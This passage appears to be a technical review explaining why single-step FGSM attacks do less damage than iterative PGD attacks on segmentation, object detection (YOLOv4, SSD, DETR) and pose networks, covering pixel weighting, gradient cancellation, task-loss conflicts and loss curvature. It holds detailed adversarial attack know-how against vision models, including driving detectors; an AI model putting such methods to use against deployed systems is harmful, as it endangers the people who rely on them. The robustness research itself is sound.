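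Suppose that the losses at 10,000 correctly classified pixels are equally sensitive to one input value, and that raising this value would increase the loss at 5,100 of them and decrease it at 4,900. The summed gradient is positive, so FGSM raises the value by the full ε, just as it would if the loss increased at all 10,000. But the average loss rises only 2% as much as it would in that case, and the change, on its own, makes 4,900 pixels harder to misclassify.

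The loss from cancellation can be written in terms of the L1 norm, which gives the gain that FGSM predicts. If the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each pixel, the predicted gain in the average loss would be

ε · (‖g₁‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁ + … + ‖g_N‖₁) / N

With one perturbation for all of them, it is

ε · ‖g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N‖₁ / N

The second cannot exceed the first, and they are equal only if, for every input value, no two pixels have gradients of opposite sign. The ratio of the second to the first would therefore measure how much the pixels conflict, from 1 for no conflict to nearly 0 for almost complete cancellation.

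### Removing the wrong pixels from a single step

Gu and colleagues isolated one part of the weighting problem, the effect of pixels that the network already mislabels on the clean image. Their SegFGSM is FGSM with a loss that counts only correctly labeled pixels, so the mislabeled ones no longer affect the direction of the step. If mislabeled pixels were the main reason for FGSM's weakness, SegFGSM should come close to PGD.

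| mIoU at ε = 8 (Gu and colleagues) | FGSM | SegFGSM | PGD10 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet, undefended | 36.76 | 30.80 | 5.21 | 19% |
| VOC, DeepLabv3, undefended | 37.59 | 31.58 | 4.36 | 18% |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, undefended | 43.76 | 38.53 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3, undefended | 42.79 | 37.97 | 1.07 | 12% |
| VOC, PSPNet, PGD3-trained | 55.33 | 53.98 | 20.04 | 4% |
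| Cityscapes, PSPNet, PGD3-trained | 57.5 | 56.53 | 28.79 | 3% |

SegFGSM beats FGSM on every network, by 5 or 6 points on the undefended ones, but remains far weaker than ten steps of PGD. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the gap between FGSM and PGD10. Removing the wrong pixels closes less than a fifth of that gap on undefended networks and almost none of it on the two adversarially trained ones. This difference may arise because adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, which would give the correct pixels more weight from the start and leave less for SegFGSM to fix. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

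PGD10 gets these results with ordinary cross-entropy, so it gives more weight to misclassified pixels, as FGSM does, and this bias should grow as more labels flip. The weighting makes an attack less efficient, but it evidently doesn't stop the attack from succeeding at this budget in ten steps.

Gu and colleagues' paper gives λ = 1 for SegFGSM, the one-step attack, but this is almost certainly a misprint for λ = 0, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. The method multiplies the loss of correctly classified pixels by 1 − λ and that of misclassified pixels by λ. In the multi-step attack, λ equals (t − 1)/(2T) at step t of T, so it starts at 0 and rises towards one half. A one-step attack therefore counts only the correctly classified pixels, which agrees with the paper's description of the method, whereas λ = 1 would count only the misclassified ones.

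SegFGSM also leaves part of the weighting problem in place. Among correctly classified pixels, one with a true-class probability of 0.6 still has 400 times the weight of one at 0.999. The experiment therefore measures only how much the already misclassified pixels weaken the attack, and a single step that weighted the correct pixels better might do more damage than SegFGSM.

The right weighting is unclear, because recent attacks take nearly opposite approaches. Matyasko and colleagues start with the correctly classified pixels that the model is more confident about. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises that threshold as the attack proceeds, on the theory that low-confidence pixels are the easiest to flip and that the damage then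 spreads. Both papers report beating SegPGD and CosPGD, Matyasko's with 300 steps and Song's with between 3 and 50. Neither compares its attack with the other or tests its weighting in a single step that uses the whole perturbation budget.

Pixel weights still matter in long attacks when the budget is small. Croce and colleagues ran several attacks for 300 steps against an undefended network on VOC, with a budget of half a level. CosPGD, which gradually reduces the weight of misclassified pixels, left 46.9% of pixels correct, while a loss that leaves those pixels out left 33.2%.

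### Do the pixel gradients really disagree?

Since the wrong pixels account for less than a fifth of the gap, cancellation among the correct ones could plausibly explain some of the rest. This would be easy to measure by computing the gradient separately for a sample of pixels and counting how often two pixels' gradients have opposite signs at the same input value. No one appears to have published such a count for a segmentation network. Agnihotri and colleagues plot changes in gradient direction, but they compare the attack's total gradient at one step with that at the next, which doesn't show whether pixels agree within a step.

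Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, come closest. They treat each pixel as a separate task and ask how the length of the average gradient depends on the number of pixels, M, that the attacker tries to change at once. If the pixel gradients have mean zero and the same typical length, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their theorem reduces to

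length of average gradient ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

Adding pixels doesn't change the length when ρ = 1, but when ρ = 0 the length falls as 1/√M. For the 524,288 pixels of a 1024 × 512 image, it would then be 724 times shorter than for one pixel. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model with infinitely many uncorrelated outputs would be impossible to fool on all of them, and offer this as a formal explanation of why segmentation networks seem more robust than classifiers.

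But a very small correlation undoes most of the protection. With ρ = 0.01, the average gradient over half a million pixels is a tenth as long as a single pixel's, instead of 1/724 as long. Pixels in the same car or the same stretch of road are surely more correlated than that, and ten PGD steps can break nearly every label, which suggests that real networks are far from the independent case. The zero-mean assumption is also doubtful. Mao and colleagues justify it by saying that the model has converged, but convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and the gradient with respect to the image need not average to zero.

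Mao and colleagues used a DRN-105, a convolutional segmentation network, trained on Cityscapes. They attacked only randomly chosen sets of output pixels, varied the size of the sets, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. As the sets got larger, the average gradient got shorter, and accuracy under both FGSM and PGD went up. Adding pixels had the strongest effect when the sets were small. Mao and colleagues attribute this partly to correlation, because a few randomly chosen pixels are usually far apart and have little in common, whereas a large set includes many neighbours.

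The shorter gradient is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because Mao and colleagues measured its length with the L2 norm, which can shrink even when pixels don't conflict. Suppose that two pixels depend on separate parts of the image. They don't conflict, since the attacker can perturb each part to suit its own pixel. The L1 norm of their average gradient equals the average of their two L1 norms, but the L2 norm falls by a factor of about 1.4 if the two gradients are equally long. The L1 norm is the relevant one for attacks that limit the change to each input value. The accuracy results are better evidence because they come from attacks of this kind, and they suggest that breaking many pixels with one perturbation is harder than breaking a few.

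PGD became less effective as well as FGSM, so cancellation, like the weighting problem, affects both attacks. It can explain the gap between them only if it affects FGSM more. It plausibly does, because FGSM applies the full ε at every near-tie, while PGD applies a fraction of it and then recomputes the gradient. Mao and colleagues show that the difficulty exists, but their experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap it accounts for.

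### Context smoothing

Song and colleagues propose a further difficulty, which they call perturbation smoothing. A segmentation network decides each label partly from its surroundings, since a grey patch in the middle of a road, for example, is probably road too. If an attack disturbs the evidence at one position, the evidence from neighbouring positions may be enough to restore the right label. On this view, an attack has to disrupt whole neighbourhoods because the network tends to correct scattered errors.

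Song and colleagues support this idea by attacking different sets of pixels. Attacks that counted only foreground pixels (those belonging to objects) did more damage than attacks that counted every pixel. The researchers attribute this to foreground pixels lying near the boundaries between objects, where the context is less consistent. In a separate test, attacks on correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect.

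Both results have simpler explanations. The foreground result may come from the way mIoU weights all VOC classes equally, since all but one of them are foreground. An attack that ignores the background will therefore usually lower mIoU more, whether or not the network smooths anything. Croce and colleagues saw this effect when they gave pixels of rare classes more weight. On the same undefended VOC network and with the same budget of half a level, the reweighted attack left more pixels correct than the unweighted one (37.9% against 33.2%) but produced a lower mIoU (10.1 against 13.0). The pixels with a confidence of 1 have large margins and almost no gradient, which would make them hard to flip even if each one depended only on its own small patch of the image.

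Context smoothing also would not obviously hurt single-step attacks more than iterative ones. The gradient at the clean image already accounts for context, because it includes the effect of every input value on every label. If the neighbours' evidence just added to a pixel's own, FGSM would attack all of it at once. Smoothing could widen the gap between the two kinds of attack only if the influence of the surroundings changes during the attack, for instance if a pixel becomes much easier to flip once its neighbours have flipped. An iterative attack would pick up this change when it recomputed the gradient, and FGSM would miss it. Song and colleagues designed their attack to exploit the spread of flipped labels from pixel to pixel, but they tested it only as an iterative attack with small steps, and its success could also come from its choice of pixels and its extra weight on the foreground.

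## What changes when a model has several kinds of output?

Every term in a segmentation network's loss measures how badly the network classified a pixel. An object detector's loss mixes errors of class, position and sometimes objectness. A pose network predicts only joint positions, but if it uses heatmaps, its loss covers every point in each heatmap, while its score depends only on the brightest one. An attack on a detector or a heatmap-based pose network can therefore raise the loss a lot without changing the final prediction.

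### From raw outputs to final boxes

YOLOv4, a detector built for speed, has a loss with three parts:

L = L_obj + L_loc + L_cls

The objectness loss, L_obj, is a cross-entropy over every box the network proposes. It penalises low objectness where there is an object and high objectness where there is none. The localization loss, L_loc, measures how badly a predicted box fits the true one. The classification loss, L_cls, covers only the boxes that contain an object. SSD has no objectness score. It treats "background" as one more class, so its classification loss also covers whether an object is there.

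A detector's outputs share a backbone and branch only in the last layers. After those layers, the detector discards boxes with low confidence and applies non-maximum suppression to the rest. The training loss includes neither step, so an attacker who follows its gradient gets no direct information about which boxes will survive.

Suppose a detector keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and gives the box around a dog 0.98. An attack that lowers this confidence to 0.60 raises the cross-entropy for that box from 0.02 to 0.51, a factor of about 25, but the detector still reports the dog. The lower confidence reduces average precision only if false detections now rank above the dog.

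Position has a similar tolerance. YOLOv4's localization loss is the sum of 1 minus the IoU, the squared distance between the two boxes' centres divided by the squared diagonal of the smallest rectangle around both, and a penalty for mismatched aspect ratios. If a square box slides sideways by just under a third of its width, the loss rises from 0 to about 0.54, but the IoU stays just above 0.5, so the detection still counts as correct at the usual threshold.

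Non-maximum suppression makes it harder to hide an object than to invent one. A detector usually places several overlapping boxes on a dog, and if an attack removes the most confident box, the filter keeps the next one, so the attacker has to push all of them below the confidence threshold. To invent a dog on an empty lawn, the attacker needs to raise only one box above the threshold, because no stronger box will displace it.

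### Two tasks, one perturbation

Zhang and Wang measured how the classification and localization tasks interact in an SSD detector. They attacked it with one step at ε = 8, using the loss from either task, and measured the damage before non-maximum suppression, on boxes that started close to a true object. Each attack lowered both classification accuracy and average overlap with the true boxes, which they attribute to the shared backbone.

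Yet when Zhang and Wang plotted the two gradients against each other for each input value, their sizes differed and their directions often disagreed. An attack on one task can still harm the other despite these differences. Suppose that the two gradients have the same sign at 60% of the input values, and that the localization gradient is equally large everywhere. An FGSM step computed for classification then moves 60% of the values in the direction that raises the localization loss and 40% in the direction that lowers it. To a first approximation, the localization loss rises by 20% as much as it would under a step computed for localization.

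An attacker can try to hurt both tasks by adding the losses. With g_c for the classification gradient and g_l for the localization gradient, the FGSM perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g_c + g_l)

Where g_c and g_l have opposite signs at an input value, the one with the larger magnitude determines the direction of the step. If g_c is ten times as large as g_l everywhere, the result is exactly the perturbation for classification alone. The direction therefore depends on the balance between the two parts, which the detector's designers chose to make training work.

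The size of the change in a loss is also a poor guide to how much an attack hurts detection. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reports that classification attacks on SSD-based detectors change the classification loss far more than localization attacks change the localization loss, and concludes that classification is the more vulnerable task. But the two losses have different units, so these changes can't be compared directly. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, PGD on the classification loss cut a standard SSD's mAP from 72.1 to 1.5, and PGD on the localization loss cut it to 0.0.

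Zhang and Wang also found some indirect evidence that summing the losses weakens a single-step attack. They trained one SSD on single-step attacks against the summed loss. For a second SSD, they computed a separate step for each task and kept whichever raised the total loss more. The first model scored 18.3 mAP under classification attacks and 27.2 under localization attacks, while the second scored 29.1 and 31.9. They attribute the difference to conflict between the two tasks' gradients. The comparison shows which attack is better for training, but it doesn't directly measure how much damage the summed attack does.

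### Repeating the wrong attack

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked YOLOv4 using each part of its loss separately and using the sum. They used two driving datasets, COCO_traffic (the part of COCO with eight road-related classes) and KITTI (cars, cyclists and pedestrians). PGD took ten steps of 1 level each. The table shows how many mAP points each attack removed.

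| Points removed at ε = 8 (Choi and Tian) | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD10 | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization loss | 3.30 | 3.24 | 10.44 | 10.66 |
| Classification loss | 3.22 | 3.58 | 9.65 | 9.59 |
| Objectness loss | 12.45 | 47.08 | 27.31 | 55.83 |
| Sum of all three | 12.33 | 46.88 | 22.04 | 55.48 |

The clean scores were 66.10 on COCO_traffic and 80.10 on KITTI. With the objectness loss, YOLOv4 shows the usual gap between single-step and iterative attacks. On COCO_traffic, it keeps 81% of its score after one step and 29% after ten. With the classification or localization loss, ten steps do no more damage than one. Extra steps only make an attack better at raising the loss the attacker chose, so they don't help if that loss has little to do with the final boxes.

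It is less clear why these two losses fail. They may rise a lot without affecting which boxes survive, or they may barely rise, for instance because their gradients are uninformative. Choi and Tian don't report the loss values, which would distinguish these cases. They also give no results for random noise of the same size, so part of the 3-point drop may not be due to the gradient.

The classification attack may do less damage to YOLOv4 than to SSD because the two models separate objects from background differently. SSD treats "background" as a class, so raising its classification loss can turn objects into background and background into objects. YOLOv4 uses its objectness output for that decision, so raising its classification loss can at most change a box's label. Consistent with this, Choi and Tian saw many false detections under the objectness attack and far fewer under the classification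 and localization attacks. This doesn't explain why attacking the localization loss destroys SSD's performance but barely affects YOLOv4's. One possible reason is that SSD's localization loss keeps growing as a box moves away from its target, whereas YOLOv4's levels off once the two no longer overlap, but nobody has tested this.

Attacks on class labels can also succeed against YOLO detectors. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the iterative attack of Xie and colleagues, which targets the class scores of many candidate boxes, reduced the earlier YOLOv3 to 0.1 mAP. The choice of boxes and the exact form of the loss evidently matter as much as whether it is a "classification" loss.

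Choi and Tian offer a geometric explanation for the strength of the objectness attack. They generated many perturbed versions of one KITTI photograph with each loss and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The objectness points lay between the other two groups and overlapped both, so they argue that an objectness attack is more likely to harm all three tasks at once. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one example and t-SNE can distort distances. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that classification and localization both depend heavily on the objectness estimate.

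On KITTI, adding the other task losses to objectness interferes more with one-step FGSM than with ten-step PGD. Using the summed loss instead of objectness alone takes 5.3 points off FGSM's 27.3 but only 0.35 off PGD's 55.8, and the same pattern holds at budgets of 2, 4 and 6. On COCO_traffic, however, the sum lowers FGSM's result by less than half a point at every budget.

Even on KITTI, this interference explains only a small part of the gap. When an attacker uses the objectness loss alone, there is no conflict between tasks, yet FGSM still removes less than half as much as PGD10. A poor choice of loss can't explain the rest by itself either, because both attacks follow the same loss. However, the objectness loss sums terms from many boxes, and those boxes may conflict with one another, as pixels can in segmentation.

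### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Detection transformers, beginning with DETR, make a small, fixed number of predictions and learn to match each one to at most one object. They have no objectness map covering the image and don't need non-maximum suppression. If that filtering were the main protection against single-step attacks, DETR should lack that protection.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four DETR models using only the classification loss. The smallest model scored 42.0 mAP on clean COCO images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a stricter measure than the mAP above. FGSM lowered this to 32.7 with a budget of about 8 levels, 29.3 with about 13 and 18.8 with about 26. Ten steps of PGD with a stated limit of 10 levels lowered it to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on the step size. The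 gap between FGSM and PGD therefore doesn't seem to depend on non-maximum suppression, which DETR models don't use. However, the budgets aren't directly comparable, because Nazeri and colleagues describe the PGD limit as applying at each step and say that PGD's perturbations were relatively large.

The classification loss affects DETR the way it affects SSD, not the way it affects YOLOv4. DETR also has a "no object" class, so its class scores decide whether a detection exists. Nazeri and colleagues built another attack that adds box-position losses and losses from DETR's intermediate layers. After up to 200 iterations, it did more damage than PGD to two of the four models on COCO, slightly less to the other two, and less to all four on KITTI. The two attacks also control perturbation size differently, so the results don't show that more kinds of loss make an attack stronger.

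*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that targets the encoder's attention weights and uses no detection loss. These weights determine how much each region of the image draws on every other region. The attack first runs the model on the clean image and records the attention scores for regions inside the detected boxes. It then corrupts a copy of those scores, for example by making them all equal or reversing their order, and takes ten PGD steps towards the corrupted scores at ε = 8.

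This reduced the same DETR model from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP, about a quarter of what the strongest earlier attack left with the same budget and number of steps. Four kinds of corruption all left less than 3 mAP. Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the damage spreads because every later prediction uses the encoder's output. If they are right, an attacker may do more damage by disrupting what the tasks share than by balancing the tasks' losses. They tested only the ten-step version, so it is unknown whether a single-step attack would benefit too.

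### When the loss rises but the joint stays put

In pose estimation, the loss and the score can disagree even for a single joint. Suppose the target for the wrist is a 64 × 64 heatmap containing a round bump of height 1 with a standard deviation of one point, and the network's clean output matches it exactly. If an attack raises every point by 0.02, the summed squared error is 4,096 × 0.02², or 1.64, but the brightest point is still at the wrist. If the attack instead reduces the bump to just under half its height and creates another of just over half the height far away, the predicted wrist moves and the prediction counts as an error under PCKh. The squared error in this case is about 1.57, so an attacker choosing the change with the higher loss would pick the one that leaves the predicted wrist in place.

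A related problem is that an attack that raises the squared error exaggerates whatever errors are already there. At a heatmap point with brightness h and target t, the squared error changes with h at the rate 2(h − t), so the attack pushes h further from t. If the network gives the true wrist a brightness of 1.05 instead of 1, the attack pushes its brightness higher, which makes the correct prediction more secure. Repeating the step doesn't correct this, because the error grows in the same direction.

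Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a loss tied more closely to the score. It compares the correct answer with a wrong one:

Houdini loss = P(γ > s_true − s_wrong) × task loss

Here s_true and s_wrong are the network's scores for the two answers, and γ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task loss is the actual penalty for the wrong answer, such as a missed joint, and needn't be differentiable. The probability is differentiable and approaches 1 as the wrong answer's score rises further above the true answer's, so the Houdini loss approaches the task loss from below.

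For pose, Cisse and colleagues take as the wrong answer the brightest heatmap point more than half a head from the true joint. The gradient of the loss with respect to the heatmap is then zero everywhere except at two points. The attack tries to dim the true one and brighten its strongest rival outside the tolerance, and it ignores the background. The size of this push is proportional to the task loss times

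e^(−(s_true − s_wrong)²/2)

If the heights lie between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 0.61 and 1, so a confidently placed joint gets nearly as much weight as an uncertain one.

Cisse and colleagues attacked a stacked hourglass network, a widely used heatmap design, on 3,000 MPII images. Attacks using the Houdini loss brought PCKh to zero in about 100 iterations, while attacks using squared error had not done similar damage after 300. Houdini also reduced PCKh to 50 with a perturbation about 23% smaller, measured by root mean square change, and halved the mIoU of a segmentation network on Cityscapes with one about 30% smaller. When the aim was a particular wrong pose, Houdini had almost no advantage at a PCKh of 50.

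A better loss helps, but probably not enough to make up for taking one step instead of many. In the multi-person pose results, FGSM needed dozens of times the perturbation budget to match a ten-step attack, while Houdini reduces the perturbation size by a far smaller factor. This comparison is rough because the two results measure size differently. The pose experiments with Houdini were also all iterative, and a single step may gain more from a better loss than a long attack does.

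### Heatmaps or coordinates?

If the heatmap loss misdirects attacks, networks that output coordinates directly should be easier to break, since their loss measures how far each joint is from its true position. Shah and colleagues found that they are. They built both kinds of network on the same ResNet backbone and used a ten-step attack at ε = 8. The coordinate network, DeepPose, kept 6.8% of its clean PCKh, while the heatmap network kept 17.3%. The difference was larger under FGSM. The comparison probably understates the heatmap's advantage, because DeepPose's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet and this heatmap network's was not. A heatmap network with a pretrained backbone was almost as robust as the best model in the study.

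Experiments show that heatmap networks resist these attacks better, but the explanation is only plausible. Shah and colleagues say that the resistance "could be due to" the looser link between heatmap loss and PCKh. The Houdini results support this, since attacking with a loss closer to PCKh did more damage to a heatmap network. Shah's targeted attacks also support it, since they often left two bumps in a heatmap, one at the chosen wrong position and one still at the true joint. The attack has then improved its loss, but the prediction moves only if the new bump is brighter.

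The heatmap and coordinate networks also differ in architecture, not only in loss. The heatmap network has extra layers that build up an image, and these could explain some of its advantage. One could separate the two effects by attacking the heatmap network with a loss on the predicted coordinates, or with Houdini, and checking whether its advantage disappeared, but Shah and colleagues did not do this.

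They also measured the shape of the bumps in an hourglass network's heatmaps and found it nearly unchanged under attack, so the network seems to still produce clean bumps, even in the wrong places. The uniform brightening in the example above is possible in principle, but their attacks mostly didn't produce it.

Shah and colleagues also suggest that a heatmap can only place a joint inside the image, while a coordinate network can place it anywhere. Their coordinate network did produce impossible poses when attacked. This probably has little effect on the score, because PCKh counts a wrist as wrong whether it is one head length from its true position or outside the image.

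## How does the curvature of the loss limit one long step?

A badly chosen loss weakens both FGSM and PGD, so it can't fully explain why one step does so much less damage than ten. Only FGSM uses the clean image's gradient for its whole move. If the gradient changes along the way, the later part of that move follows an outdated direction. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves, so it determines how far FGSM's one gradient stays useful.

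### The term that FGSM leaves out

FGSM's derivation treats the loss as linear inside the ε-box. A better approximation adds a quadratic term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here gᵀδ is the linear part, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every pixel value. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for value i changes as value j rises, and δᵀHδ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of values. Writing s for sign(g) and putting in FGSM's perturbation, δ = εs, gives

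gain in loss ≈ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

The first term is the gain under FGSM's linear approximation and is never negative, but the second can have either sign. If the second is negative, with sᵀHs = −c, the total gain grows with ε only up to ε = ‖g‖₁/c. It falls back to zero at ε = 2‖g‖₁/c, and for larger ε the attack lowers the loss.

Doubling the budget doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more at larger budgets. This fits the segmentation results, where FGSM fell behind the iterative attack only as the budget grew, although the attack settings also contributed to the gap.

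The quadratic term also makes the best direction for one pixel value depend on how the others have changed. FGSM uses none of the entries in H, which number about 2.5 trillion for a colour image of 1024 × 512 pixels.

### An example with two pixel values

Take an image with only two values, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = x + 0.5y − 2xy

The clean image is at the origin, where the loss is 0, and ε = 1. The gradient is (1 − 2y, 0.5 − 2x), which equals (1, 0.5) at the origin. Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the linear approximation gives a gain of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The actual loss there is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, because the quadratic term subtracts 2. The attack therefore lowers the loss below its value on the clean image.

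An iterative attack with sign steps of 0.3 starts in the same direction but soon turns:

| Step | Position (x, y) | Gradient there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (1, −0.7) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.3) | (1.6, −1.3) | 1.29 |
| 4 | (1, −0.6) | (2.2, −1.5) | 1.90 |
| 5 | (1, −0.9) | (2.8, −1.5) | 2.35 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | (3, −1.5) | 2.50 |

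After the first step, x is above 0.25, so raising y now lowers the loss. The attack lowers y instead and ends at (1, −1) with a loss of 2.5. This is the maximum in the box, because the loss is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed, so the maximum must be at a corner, and the other three corners have losses of −0.5, 1.5 and −3.5.

Even with a shorter step, FGSM would be much weaker than the iterative attack. Along FGSM's direction, the loss at (t, t) is 1.5t − 2t², which peaks at 0.28 when t = 0.375, only 11% of what the iterative attack achieves. FGSM steps too far, but it also moves toward the wrong corner, which can only be detected by computing the gradient again at a second point.

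Experiments on classifiers offer some evidence that the choice of corner matters most. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, then repeated the training with every PGD perturbation moved to a corner of the box. The networks were about equally robust (50.48% and 50.64% accuracy under attack), so allowing perturbations inside the box added no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that PGD's advantage comes from using several steps to find a good corner.

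### The objection that ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Many vision networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, each class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values. The space of images therefore divides into regions within which the scores are exactly linear, so their second derivatives, which measure curvature, are zero almost everywhere.

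The loss still curves within a region, because the softmax and the logarithm come after the scores. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the Hessian exactly:

H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

The columns of W are the gradients of the class scores with respect to the image, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. If a perturbation δ changes the score of class k by aₖ, the formula gives

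δᵀHδ = Σ pₖaₖ² − (Σ pₖaₖ)²

This curvature is the variance of the score changes, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the loss never curves downwards within a region. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) had already proved that the Hessian of such networks has no negative eigenvalues at almost every image.

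If its step stays inside one region, FGSM therefore raises the loss by at least as much as the linear approximation predicts, and sometimes by far more. Suppose a two-class network is confident, with a margin of 5, and the step lowers this margin by 10. At the clean image, the loss changes by only 0.0067 per unit of margin, so the predicted increase is 0.067. The actual increase is 5.0, about 75 times larger.

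The loss in the two-variable example curves downwards along the FGSM direction, so the example can't describe a ReLU network with a cross-entropy loss inside one region. In such a network, the loss can curve downwards only if the step crosses from one region to another. The same is true of a segmentation network's loss, since an average of upward-curving losses also curves upwards. In other designs, the loss can curve downwards in other ways. Transformers multiply functions of the image together in their attention layers, so their scores aren't piecewise linear. A box loss that levels off when two boxes stop overlapping must also curve downwards somewhere.

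Region crossings can change the gradient drastically even in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters on FGSM images. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small-scale noise. Nearly all of this filter's units were off on clean images, but random noise within the budget switched on almost half of them, and each newly active unit contributed to the gradient.

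For a network with a single filter, the paper gives a formula for the cosine between the gradients before and after the noise. If all units have equal output weights, the cosine is the number of units that are on both times, divided by the square root of the product of the number on before and the number on after. If 2% of units are on before the noise and 50% are on after it, including the original 2%, the cosine is 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2, so the second gradient is nearly at right angles to the first. In the four-filter network, the measured cosine was 0.08, and setting the one noisy filter to zero raised it to 0.71.

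In principle, an attacker could use the Hessian to take a single better-informed step. Yao and colleagues tried one version on an MNIST classifier, using the Hessian to adjust the gradient's direction. Their attack was weaker than plain FGSM, leaving accuracy at 82.04% compared with 60.37%. This may be partly because a local Hessian contains no information about region boundaries further out. But the ten-step attack in the same comparison was also weaker than FGSM, leaving accuracy at 77.27%, so the attack settings may have been poor.

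### Three ways to measure curvature

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the worst error of the linear approximation anywhere in the box:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the box of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ |

This local linearity error, γ, limits how far FGSM can fall short of the best attack. FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no perturbation in the box can raise it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so the shortfall is at most 2γ. In the two-variable example, γ = 2, so the bound is 4 and the actual shortfall is 3.

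Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8. It was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more steps. In cross-entropy, a γ of 10 means that the linear prediction of the true class's probability is off by a factor of about 22,000, while a γ of 0.1 means it is off by about 10%. Under a strong attack, the networks with large γ had 0.0% accuracy and those with small γ had about 46%.

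The measure ignores the direction of the error, though. In the example, the error is 2 both at (1, 1), where the loss is lower than predicted, and at (1, −1), where it is higher. A large γ therefore shows only that FGSM might fail badly. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) evaluates the same error only at the point FGSM reaches, which is more relevant here, but it also discards the sign.

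Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead estimate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. They don't use the exact second derivative, since that sees only one ReLU region. They compare gradients a short distance h apart:

Hz ≈ ( ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ) / h

The estimate uses a finite h, so it includes the effect of any ReLU units that switch between the two points. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, an undefended ResNet-18 had a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial images greatly reduced the large ones.

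FGSM's step moves partly along the few directions in which the loss has large curvature, so that curvature affects the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature in the undefended network, compared with about 0.02 between two random directions. After fine-tuning, the cosine was 0.90. This curvature is upward, so near the clean image it adds to FGSM's gain.

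The third measure asks how much the gradient turns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as

average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

over images x and random points η in the box. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction everywhere in the box, and a value near 0 means that gradients at different points are almost perpendicular. In the two-variable example, the cosine between the gradient at the origin and the gradient at (1, 1) is −0.87, so by the end of the FGSM step the gradient has nearly reversed.

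Gradient alignment is probably the most useful of the three measures for explaining FGSM's weakness, because it ignores changes in the gradient's length. Logistic regression has a curved loss, so its linearity error and largest eigenvalue are both above zero. Yet FGSM is the best possible attack on it, because the gradient changes only in length. However, FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the share of pixel values whose gradient sign changes would be a more direct measure than alignment. Alignment is also measured at random points in the box, which may be unlike the points that an attack visits.

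When catastrophic overfitting set in on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with FGSM at ε = 8, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Afterwards, the FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer pointed in similar directions. This is the clearest case of FGSM failing as the gradient begins to turn inside the box, but it comes from a network whose training had gone wrong.

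### How much of the gap does curvature explain on classifiers?

For ordinary undefended classifiers, the best evidence is a comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues of the same network before and after adversarial fine-tuning:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (high curvature) | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned (low curvature) | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

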